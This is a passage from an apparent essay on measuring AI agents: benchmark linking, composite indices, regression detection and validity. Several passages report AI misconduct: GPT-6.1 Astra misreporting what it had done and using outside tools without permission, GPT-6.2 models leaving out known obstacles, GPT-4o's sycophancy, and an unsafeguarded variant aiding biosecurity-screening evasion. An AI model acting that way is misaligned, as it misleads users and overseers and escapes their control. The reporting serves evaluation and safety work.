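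The log-odds link assumes that the new test is harder by the same amount for every build. This assumption failed on Terminal-Bench, where the fixes and longer limit raised GPT-5.4's log-odds by 0.35. The same increase would have put Mythos Preview at 86.6 percent, but it scored 92.1. The two models also used different scaffolds, which may partly explain the gap. This is another reason to run several old builds on both tests, since their scores would reveal such a disagreement.

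The link also requires build 10's two scores to be equally trustworthy. If the team chose build 10 because it did best on the old test, its score of 88 there is probably too high. The new test then looks harder than it is, and the link makes every later build's score too high. With 200 tasks in each test, chance also gives the link a standard error of about 0.27 in log-odds, roughly the size of the gain from build 10 to build 11. After four changes of test, the combined standard error would be about 0.54, or 13 points for a build near 50 percent.

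Some old tasks can stay in the new test to link the two versions. Zheng and Yang cite Habba and colleagues, who hold the estimated parameters of these shared tasks fixed as a benchmark grows. This works only while the shared tasks stay secret, because a leaked task makes every later build look more capable.

A good link also can't fix a score that has stopped measuring its construct. The SWE-bench figures fit together well, but they would fit just as well if training exposure had inflated both scores. OpenAI was therefore right to end its series and recommend another test. A team should do the same when it redefines the construct, when its old builds give links that differ by more than the noise, or when no old build will run, for instance because a provider has withdrawn the underlying model. It should mark the old chart with the date and reason it ended, and give the new score a new name.

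## How an average hides a fall in one part

An average can mislead even when the tasks, the judge and the raters' standards all stay the same. Suppose the Packhorse team tracks three capability scores and one safety score, each between 0 and 1. Build 20 scores 0.70 on each capability and 0.90 on safety. Build 21 scores 0.80 on each capability and 0.60 on safety. Both builds average 0.75, but Build 21 mishandles 40 percent of risky requests, up from 10 percent in Build 20.

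*Compensation* occurs when a gain in one part offsets a loss in another. How much a gain can offset depends on the rule that combines the parts.

| Rule | Build 20 | Build 21 | Trade-off it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.750 | 0.750 | A point is worth the same on every part, at every level |
| Geometric mean | 0.745 | 0.744 | Equal percentage changes cancel out |
| Harmonic mean | 0.741 | 0.738 | As above, but low scores count for more |
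| Minimum | 0.700 | 0.600 | Nothing makes up for the weakest part |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats all four as one family:

M = [(x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and with p = −1 the harmonic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls toward minus infinity. The lower p is, the less a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another.

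The geometric mean is often used to keep high scores from offsetting low ones, but it barely changes here. Each of the three capability scores rose by a factor of 1.143 and safety fell by a factor of 0.667, so the product of the scores changed by a factor of 1.143³ × 0.667, or 0.995. The geometric mean penalizes a low score heavily only when that score is close to zero. An agent with perfect capability scores and a safety score of 0 would have an arithmetic mean of 0.75 and a geometric mean of 0.

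The minimum does react, but it depends only on the weakest part. If safety had fallen from 0.90 to 0.75, the minimum would have risen from 0.70 to 0.75, because build 20's weakest parts were its capabilities.

### Stated weights and actual influence

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a technical guide to such totals for people who rank countries on things like competitiveness or sustainable development. An agent's builders face the same decisions about how to scale, weight and combine scores.

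Scaling puts the parts in a common unit. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest value on record and divides by the range. If staff have only ever rated Packhorse between 5 and 9, this turns a 7 into 50 and an 8 into 75, on a scale from 0 to 100. The team's present method, multiplying by ten, turns them into 70 and 80. The same improvement adds 25 points under min-max scaling and 10 under the present method, so switching to min-max scaling has the same effect as multiplying the rating's weight by 2.5. Standardizing subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so that every part varies by the same amount over the period the team used to set the scale.

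The weights in a weighted sum are exchange rates between its parts, though people tend to read them as statements of importance. Whoever gave tasks a weight of 0.6 in Packhorse's headline score because "tasks matter most" also agreed, probably without noticing, to accept three more mishandled safety prompts for every two extra bugs fixed.

The weights don't determine how much each part drives the total from week to week, because that also depends on how much the part varies. Its share of the total's variance is

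share = weight × covariance(part, total) / variance(total)

If the parts vary independently, each share is proportional to (weight × standard deviation)². Suppose the team looks back over 20 weeks and finds the following.

| Part | Stated weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 | 55% |
| Safety prompts | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1% |
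| Staff rating | 0.2 | 8 | 1.6 | 44% |

Safety and staff opinion have the same stated weight, but opinion accounts for about 60 times as much of the variance.

A saturated part has almost no influence on changes in the total, and raising its weight doesn't help much. For example, an index might be 80 percent safety and 20 percent capability. If safety goes from 99 to 99.5 over a year and capability goes from 40 to 70, the index rises from 87.2 to 93.6, and 6 of those 6.4 points come from capability. The team could truthfully call this a safety index, even though its chart would mostly show changes in capability.

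Safety failures fell by half that year, from 1 to 0.5 percent, a real achievement that added 0.4 points to the index. If they had risen fivefold, to 5 percent, the index would have lost 3.2 points, and a 16-point gain in capability would have offset the loss. Converting both parts to log-odds before weighting them would reduce this problem. On that scale the safety gain is 0.70 and the capability gain is 1.25, so with the same weights safety would account for about 69 percent of the index's rise.

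### A changed mix of tasks

An average over tasks also implicitly weights each kind of task by its share of the total. When those shares change, the average can rise even though the score on every kind of task falls, or the reverse. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*. Suppose the team scores Packhorse on 100 real jobs in spring and another 100 in fall.

| | Spring | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Easy jobs | 38 of 40 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
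| Hard jobs | 30 of 60 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All jobs | 68 of 100 (68%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

Packhorse's score rose by 12 points even though it got worse at both easy and hard jobs. This could easily happen unintentionally, because users learn which jobs an agent fails at and stop sending them. Fixing the shares of easy and hard jobs in advance prevents this. If each counts for half, the score falls from 72.5 to 65.

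### One ability or many

Whether a fall in one part matters depends on what the total is supposed to represent. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of score. In a *reflective* score, the parts are effects of one underlying quality. For example, a child's results on five arithmetic tests all reflect skill at arithmetic. If the child improves on four and slips on the fifth, the slip is probably due to bad luck or a badly written test. Averaging is then appropriate, and dropping one test changes little.

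In a *formative* score, the parts make up the total. A household's cost of living, for example, consists of rent, food, transport and so on. Rent and food prices don't have to move together, and an index without rent measures something else. Packhorse's headline score is formative because an agent that fixes more bugs won't necessarily handle dangerous requests better. A fall in one part of a formative score is therefore informative, but averaging discards that information.

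The case for treating AI capability as one quality comes from correlations. *Factor analysis*, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden qualities behind many correlated scores, finds a strong general factor in people's results on cognitive tests. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that AI models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, so one number, like an IQ, can summarize their results. Epoch AI found similar correlations between benchmarks for its general index. But Lewis doubts that such a number measures capability itself rather than a propensity to score high on benchmarks.

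Applying these correlations to a single project is also a problem, because they come from comparing many models, weak and strong, and the stronger models were usually better at everything. Among children aged 2 to 16, height and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age, but a growth spurt doesn't enlarge a child's vocabulary. Computing power may have the same role as age, since several researchers have found that AI systems' capabilities correlate highly with the amount used in pretraining. A new prompt or another round of reinforcement learning could raise one ability and lower another, even if the two correlate at 0.9 across models. To find out whether one number is enough, the Packhorse team should check whether its parts *change* together from build to build.

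### The AGI score

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about "general intelligence" largely without using the research on human intelligence tests. An exception is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities developed from a century of factor analysis, to divide cognition into ten areas, each worth up to 10 points out of 100.

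| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled although three of the ten areas didn't change. In one of those, the storage of new long-term memories, both models scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 points and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile with the score. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, similarly objects to the equal weights because a system that scores 90 percent on speed and zero on memory storage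 still gets 9 points toward general intelligence.

Fourati recalculated the totals under stricter rules, using a slightly different figure of 58 for GPT-5. Its geometric mean was 16 and its harmonic mean was 0. The 16 is somewhat suspect because it depends heavily on a constant that has nothing to do with GPT-5. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. With ten parts and one zero, making that number a thousand times larger would roughly double the result, to 31, and making it a thousand times smaller would halve it, to 8.

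Fourati prefers to average the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24. Fourati supports this choice by noting that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of visual puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 percent. This is weak support because the percentages on the two tests have no common unit. The stricter rules do have the practical advantage of rewarding a builder for repairing the worst part. If GPT-5's memory storage had risen from 0 to 30 percent, the arithmetic mean would have gained 3 points, while the geometric mean would have risen from 16 to about 55.

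A later paper, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), reads the definition as requiring parity in each of the ten areas separately, so the systems in the 2025 study don't pass. On that reading, a score of 57 doesn't mean that GPT-5 was 57 percent of the way to AGI. The remaining points might be much harder or much easier to get than the earlier ones.

### A separate index for hacking

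A builder can also split a broad index into narrower ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI, using a modified version of the method behind its general index. On the Cyber-ECI, Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

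Some commentators thought the two models were about equal, partly because they were looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because many of the benchmarks were close to saturated. The gap became visible once Epoch AI could include newer and harder tests such as ExploitGym, in which models try to exploit real vulnerabilities. A plain average of old and new tests would have understated the gap, because the models' scores hardly differed on the saturated ones.

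Even this narrower index mostly measures one of the two skills an attacker needs. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. The benchmarks mostly test exploit writing, and Epoch AI found no unsaturated public test of finding flaws in source code. Other evidence on finding flaws was mixed. At 21 organizations, counts of serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. In curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI scanners had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A company can't learn much from the Cyber-ECI about how well the model would find bugs in the company's own code.

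A single score for dangerous capabilities would also be a poor guide to more recent models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for both biological and chemical risks and AI self-improvement. It was the first model OpenAI released to reach "High" for self-improvement, but its results on one group of biology tests fell slightly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment, also found mixed changes in biology and no distinct jump.

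OpenAI doesn't average these ratings. *Path to Astra* explained that reaching the Critical threshold for cybersecurity meant the model needed stronger safeguards. Keeping the ratings separate is sensible for dangerous abilities, because being bad at biology doesn't make a model less dangerous at hacking.

### Minimum requirements

The same reasoning applies to safety scores, and each part can have its own minimum. If the Packhorse team requires at least 0.80 on safety, build 21 fails with 0.60, however capable it is. Setting separate minimums works better than using the lowest score as the overall score, which treats 0.70 on safety and 0.70 on data analysis as equally bad. The team can still use an average to choose the best of the builds that meet every minimum.

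In September 2026, OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but did poorly on alignment tests and had regressed in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

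An average would have been especially misleading here, because the gain and the loss may have had the same cause. An agent that stops asking for permission will finish more tasks. If the average includes finished tasks and gives asking for permission a modest weight, a team that keeps every change that raises the average will train the agent to stop asking.

It is less clear that OpenAI applied a fixed minimum. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the quoted remarks don't include a number. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), OpenAI had to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorized behavior, which sounds more like a trade-off than a fixed minimum. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave the company credit but argued that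 a private company shouldn't make such decisions. A published minimum would at least let outsiders check whether OpenAI had kept to it.

A minimum requirement can fail an adequate build or pass a weak one by chance. Suppose Packhorse must handle at least 95 of 100 safety prompts acceptably. A build with a true rate of exactly 95 percent has a 62 percent chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 92 percent has an 18 percent chance. If the team gives a failed build two more tries, the weaker build's chance of passing rises to 45 percent. Adding requirements makes an adequate build more likely to fail. If it has a 95 percent chance of meeting each of five independent requirements, it has only a 77 percent chance of meeting them all. The team should use enough prompts that chance has little effect on the result, and decide beforehand how many runs count.

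A minimum also doesn't reveal when a score falls but stays above it. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz reports that both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, a fault similar to one that had counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also found that resistance to jailbreaks had regressed, and adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. An average over all the evaluations might have shown almost no change, so OpenAI was right to name these regressions separately.

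Layers of protection can similarly hide a failure in one layer. SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without the classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous biological content. It rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. Every variant with the full production safeguards had consistently refused them, so testing only the complete product would have missed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request even without the classifiers.

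Suppose a model complies with 1 percent of dangerous requests, and the classifiers independently miss 1 percent of those. Together they let through one dangerous request in 10,000. If the model stops refusing altogether, that rises to one in 100, but a test of the whole system with 100 dangerous prompts would still show no failures 37 percent of the time. Testing the model with the classifiers turned off would reveal the problem almost immediately.

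## Finding regressions task by task

Gains can also hide losses within a single part of a score. Suppose a new build of Packhorse passes 156 of its 200 tasks, up from 150. It passes 16 tasks that the old build failed, but fails 10 that the old build passed. Each of those 10 is a *negative flip*, and a customer who relied on Packhorse for one of them is worse off even though the total rose.

The idea comes from research on people who work with AI advice. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues had people work with an AI adviser for 150 rounds and raised its accuracy from 80 to 85 percent halfway through. The teams improved if the new version added no new kinds of error, but performed worse than before if it added some, because people had learned when to trust the old version.

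*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a computer vision paper by Yan and colleagues, defined the *negative flip rate* as the number of negative flips divided by the total number of examples. For Packhorse, this is 10/200, or 5 percent. Some later papers divide by the number of the old version's successes instead, which gives 10/150, or 6.7 percent, so a team should say which rate it uses.

Updates to language models cause many negative flips. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied six updates that raised the average accuracy of small open models. The older models had solved 43 to 125 of the programming problems in HumanEval, and after each update the newer model failed 10 to 17 of the problems the older one had solved. The older model's confidence in its answers poorly predicted which solved problems the newer one would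 fail, so a team has to rerun the old tasks to find the regressions.

### Testing the difference

McNemar's test, from 1947, compares two versions on the same tasks. It ignores the 174 tasks on which both builds had the same result, because those can't show which build is better. If b is the number of new failures and c the number of new passes, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (10 − 16)² / 26 ≈ 1.4

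The test statistic would have to exceed 3.84 to reach the usual 95 percent level. With so few flips, an exact calculation is better. If the update made no overall difference, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the chance of 26 flips splitting at least as unevenly as 16 to 10 would be about 33 percent. The team would need a split of at least 19 to 7 to reach the 95 percent level.

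The test doesn't show that the update was harmless, either, because the measured gain of 3 points has a 95 percent interval from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 8. Pairing the results still reduces the uncertainty. The standard error of the difference is 2.5 points, but it would be 4.2 if the team treated the two scores as independent.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used a one-sided version of the test to check whether methods that make models cheaper to run also make them less accurate. One such method lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by only 0.79 percent across several benchmarks, but the benchmarks were large enough that a harmless change would produce a result this lopsided only about once in 59,000 tries.

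### Telling a real flip from chance

Some of Packhorse's ten new failures would probably have appeared without any update. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model always choose its most likely next token, did not remove the variation.

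We can estimate how many flips to expect from noise. If an unchanged agent passes a task with probability p, it passes one run and fails the next with probability p(1 − p). Adding this up over all tasks gives the expected number of new failures, which is also the variance of the number of passes if the tasks are independent. An agent whose score on 500 tasks has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, or 7.5 tasks, should therefore have about 56 new failures and 56 new passes between two identical runs. For Packhorse, a standard deviation of 1.8 points would be enough to produce 26 flips without any change to the agent.

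To find out which failures are real, the team can rerun those ten tasks ten times with each build. This takes 200 attempts, as many as one full run of the suite. If the old build passes a task 9 times out of 10 and the new build twice, the update almost certainly caused the drop, since a gap that large in this direction would occur by chance only about 0.3 percent of the time. If the counts are 6 and 5, the task was unreliable all along. The team shouldn't count the original runs, because it chose these tasks based on the old build having passed them. An agent's results on one task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another.

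Rerunning only the new failures won't reveal a task that became less reliable but happened to pass. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) had old and new versions of two small models answer 2,000 questions ten times each, then used the *Reliable Change Index* to identify which questions had reliably changed. Clinical psychologists use this index to decide whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error. It divides the change by the standard error of the difference, and a result beyond 1.96 counts as reliable. For the Llama pair, comparing single answers missed 42 percent of the questions that had reliably changed, and 25 percent of the changes it flagged were not reliable.

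Accuracy rose by 2.8 points between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. By Cacioli's count, Qwen 3 did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254, and among law questions, declines outnumbered improvements. The index flags changes too readily on questions of middling difficulty, because it assumes equal noise for every question. Two versions that each answer a question correctly half the time would be flagged as "reliably changed" in about half of comparisons. That can't explain most of the Qwen result, though, since the median change among the flagged questions was 90 percentage points.

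### From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6

Anthropic's table of automated research tasks in the Mythos Preview card allows a similar comparison between two released models.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code (best run) | 252× | 190× | worse |
| Writing a compiler (tests passed) | 69.4% | 65.8% | worse |
| Forecasting (error, so lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | worse |
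| Speeding up language-model training (average) | 16.5× | 34× | better |
| Training a four-legged robot (best score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | better |
| Second internal suite | 0.604 | 0.612 | better |

Half the results got worse even though the model improved overall, at least by an outside measure. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model tested on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten benchmarks.

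None of the three falls is good evidence of a regression. The result for low-level code is the best speedup from any run, so it depends on luck and the number of attempts. It also depends heavily on the set-up, since Opus 4.6 more than doubled its result, to 427×, with the experimental scaffold. The compiler result fell by 3.5 points. If the tests were independent and the team compared only the two totals, they would need about 1,300 tests per model to distinguish a fall that size from chance. The forecasting error rose by less than 2 percent. The bug that had limited the context length is not the explanation, because Anthropic had already rerun Opus 4.6 without it.

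The compiler result still deserves a follow-up, because writing a compiler is close to ordinary programming work. Anthropic could compare the two models test by test, but outsiders can't, because they have only one percentage per model.

### Updates that passed their tests

Comparing results task by task finds regressions only in qualities that the tasks measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well on offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to launch it. The company completed the rollout on a Friday and began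 a full rollback the following Monday.

The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had added a training signal based on the same kind of ratings, so a model that learned to win approval through flattery would also do well in the trial. OpenAI thought the problem might have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. It has since committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good.

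In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were going wrong at the worst hour. One bug sent requests to servers meant for very long inputs. Kellogg's *Anthropic full postmortem* (2025) explains that this routing was "sticky", so an affected session stayed affected. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes Anthropic's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to find the bugs.

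Even without those obstacles, such a fault would be hard to see in an average. If a faulty server handles 16 percent of requests and lowers an agent's success rate on them from 80 to 60 percent, the overall rate falls by only 3.2 points, but a user stuck on that server gets the full 20-point drop. Anthropic planned more sensitive evaluations and decided to run them continuously on its production systems, which at least tests the servers that users reach. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, marked the incident as resolved on September 17.

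Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's coding agent to three changes. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to reduce delays. It knew from its tests that results would be slightly worse, but users disliked the trade-off. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff failed to catch the bug, partly because an unrelated change hid it in most command-line sessions.

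The third change, on April 16, added an instruction for Claude to use at most 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. Anthropic later removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. A single drop among many evaluations could be chance, but this one appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and deleting the instruction had little downside. Anthropic now runs a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to these instructions. It also promised to gradually roll out changes that might make the agent less capable, and to have more staff use the public version.

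### Planning to catch a fall

A team should first decide how large a fall would matter. If Packhorse does 1,000 jobs a month, a fall of 3 points means 30 more failures. The team then needs enough runs to have a good chance of seeing a fall of that size. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, the approximate rule is

runs of each build ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the smallest fall that matters. With σ at 1.5 points, this gives 9 runs to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites the same two figures from Bjarnason and colleagues' analysis. If Packhorse's score varies by 1.8 points, the team needs 6 runs of each build to detect a 3-point fall. It should measure its own σ first, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises,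 because the variation on SWE-bench Verified may not apply to other tasks.

Extra runs only measure the same 200 tasks more exactly, so the team needs more tasks to learn about other jobs of the same kind. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of δ in the success rate, Kübler and colleagues' formula for a one-sided test requires about 6.2f/δ² tasks, where f is the share of tasks that flip. If 13 percent flip, as between the two Packhorse builds, one run on 200 tasks can detect a fall of about 6 points. Detecting a 3-point fall would take almost 900. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with only 20 to 50 tasks, which is reasonable for a new agent because early changes tend to have large effects. With the same share flipping, 50 tasks can detect a fall of about 13 points.

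Testing many kinds of task separately creates false alarms. If the team tests 20 kinds at the 5 percent level, it has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm per update. It could lower the limit to 0.25 percent for each kind, but would then need about twice as many tasks to detect the same fall. A method that takes fewer runs is to rerun both builds on a kind of task only after it raises an alarm, and act only if the fresh results also reach the 5 percent level. If performance on that kind of task hasn't changed, both checks raise an alarm only 0.25 percent of the time. But a real fall that each check has an 80 percent chance of detecting has only a 64 percent chance of being detected by both.

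Tests that the agent has already mastered make good alarms because their results vary little from run to run. Anthropic describes them as "graduating" from measuring progress to guarding against regressions. Suppose the team keeps 50 retired tasks that Packhorse passes 99.5 percent of the time, and investigates whenever two or more fail. An unchanged build will trigger the alarm in about 3 percent of runs, while a build whose pass rate on these tasks has dropped to 95 percent will trigger it in 72 percent. The alarm won't catch a regression that affects only harder tasks.

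Kübler and colleagues recommend removing tasks that are unlikely to flip, which let them cut one benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the useful cases. That saves money when the team is looking for slight damage from compression. Removing the retired tasks too would be a mistake, because although they seldom flip, they do when an update breaks something basic.

Even when a regression is real, restoring the old build can break tasks that the new one fixed. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of models that judge search results, upgrading from Llama 3 to 3.1 under one prompt lost 6.7 percent of the older model's correct judgments, while going back lost 21.8 percent of the newer model's. Sheng and Lu tried sending only the riskiest 10 percent of requests to the old model, but among the examples they highlight, only one showed a clear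 net gain, of 1.8 points. If all of Packhorse's flips were real, a rollback would recover 10 tasks and lose 16, so the team should usually repair the 10 broken tasks in the new build. If one of those tasks involves deleting customers' files, the team should roll back first.

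## Building an index and testing whether it is valid

The Packhorse team has good reason to replace its headline score, which mixes usefulness with harmlessness and has weights that nobody can explain. Psychologists have long built scores for qualities they can't observe directly. Lee Anna Clark and David Watson described how in a 1995 guide to constructing questionnaires, which they updated in 2019, and most of their steps also work for an agent. But such guides are written for researchers who can try their questions on hundreds of people, and a small team has only a handful of closely related builds.

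### From a definition to a set of tasks

The team begins by writing down the construct the score will measure and the decision it will inform. For usefulness, the construct might be the share of customers' coding and data jobs that Packhorse finishes acceptably without help, counting only jobs that would take a junior developer up to two days. The decision is which build customers get. The team should also write down what the score leaves out, such as deciding which jobs are worth doing. *Measuring what Matters* found that 78.2 percent of benchmark articles defined the quality they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

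Clark and Watson advise starting with more items than the final scale needs, and covering a broader range than the builder's own idea of the construct, because later analysis can remove bad items but can't add missing ones. To end up with 200 tasks, the team might collect 300 that would each take a person between half an hour and two days. It should draw them at random from customers' requests and also from jobs its developers still do by hand, since customers stop sending the kinds of job an agent fails at.

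The usual shortcut is to use whatever items are at hand, and 12.3 percent of the reviewed benchmarks chose their items only that way. The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score therefore doesn't predict how a model handles large numbers. Bugs from public code are skewed in a similar way, because the easiest ones to turn into tasks are those fixed in one small change with a test attached.

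The team then runs a pilot on systems of very different strength, say two weak ones and two strong ones, with five runs per system on each task. For every task, the team subtracts the weak pair's pass rate from the strong pair's. If the strong pair passes 8 times out of 10 and the weak pair 3 times, the task's *discrimination* is 0.5. A negative value often means that the test is faulty, for example because it rejects a better solution than its writer had in mind. With so few runs, each value has a standard error of about 0.2, so the team should read a task's transcripts before dropping it.

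An agent index needs some tasks that every current system fails, so that it has room to measure improvement in later builds. The team should keep such a task if a developer can solve it and the tests accept the solution. Questionnaire builders would usually drop an item that everyone fails, because it doesn't distinguish between respondents. Tasks that even the weak systems always pass can move to the regression tests.

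Before the first real use of the index, the team fixes the formula, the number of runs, the treatment of crashed runs and the smallest difference it will act on. It also sets a rule for retiring the index, which Akhtar and colleagues recommend for public benchmarks too. For example, the team might start writing harder tasks when a build reaches 75 percent and stop using the index to measure progress at 90 percent.

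### Reliability with a handful of builds

Psychologists usually express reliability as a number from 0 to 1:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Suppose the new suite has a random error of 2 points per run. The true scores of the four pilot systems have a standard deviation of 15 points, so the suite's reliability among them is 225 / (225 + 4), or 0.98. The true scores of the last few builds of Packhorse have a standard deviation of only 2 points, so the same suite's reliability among them is 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.5. The 0.98 is therefore the wrong figure for a team choosing between neighboring builds. Averaging four runs halves the error and raises the reliability among recent builds to 0.8.

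The most common estimate for questionnaires is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardized form, it depends only on the number of items, k, and their average correlation with one another, r:

alpha = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With 200 tasks, an average correlation of 0.05 between tasks gives an alpha of 0.91, so a long test can get an excellent alpha even if its tasks have almost nothing in common. Clark and Watson prefer to look at the average correlation, and suggest it should lie between 0.15 and 0.50.

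Even that advice assumes a decent sample. With six builds, two sets of scores must correlate above 0.81 to rule out chance at the usual 95 percent level. The builds also resemble one another. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which compared benchmarks using 53 models from 31 families. To estimate their uncertainty, they repeatedly drew whole families at random instead of single models, so that close relatives didn't count as separate evidence. Six builds of Packhorse on one underlying model are a single family, so this method can't estimate the uncertainty in their scores.

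A small team is better off running experiments than doing factor analysis, because it can copy its agent, rerun it and deliberately break it. Psychologists can't do these things to people.

### Validity as an argument

Nobody has a perfect measure of anxiety to check an anxiety questionnaire against. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed writing down what a theory predicts about people with high and low scores, and then testing those predictions. If a prediction fails, the questionnaire or the theory is wrong. Michael Kane's 2013 version is easier to apply. He treats validation as an argument that leads from a raw result to a decision, and each step needs its own evidence.

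| Step | What the Packhorse team claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A pass means the work is acceptable | Developers reject many of the passing jobs |
| Generalization | The score would be similar on other jobs of this kind | 100 fresh tasks give a score more than 12 points lower |
| Extrapolation | A better score means more jobs that customers accept | Customers accept no more work from the higher-scoring build |
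| Decision | Choosing builds by the index serves customers better than choosing without it | Builds chosen by the index need as much rework as builds the staff picked by feel |

(The 12 points are the 95 percent margin for the difference between a score on 200 tasks and one on 100 others, when the agent passes about 60 percent.)

The argument can fail even if its conclusion is true. METR took roughly this view of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, agreeing with a conclusion but thinking the report did not adequately support it.

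Extrapolation is usually the weakest step. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree with Kwa's modeling. The count of merged code may be exact, but Kwa's conclusion also assumes that the code is as good as it used to be and no wordier. Anthropic could test this assumption by having developers compare old and new code without knowing which is which.

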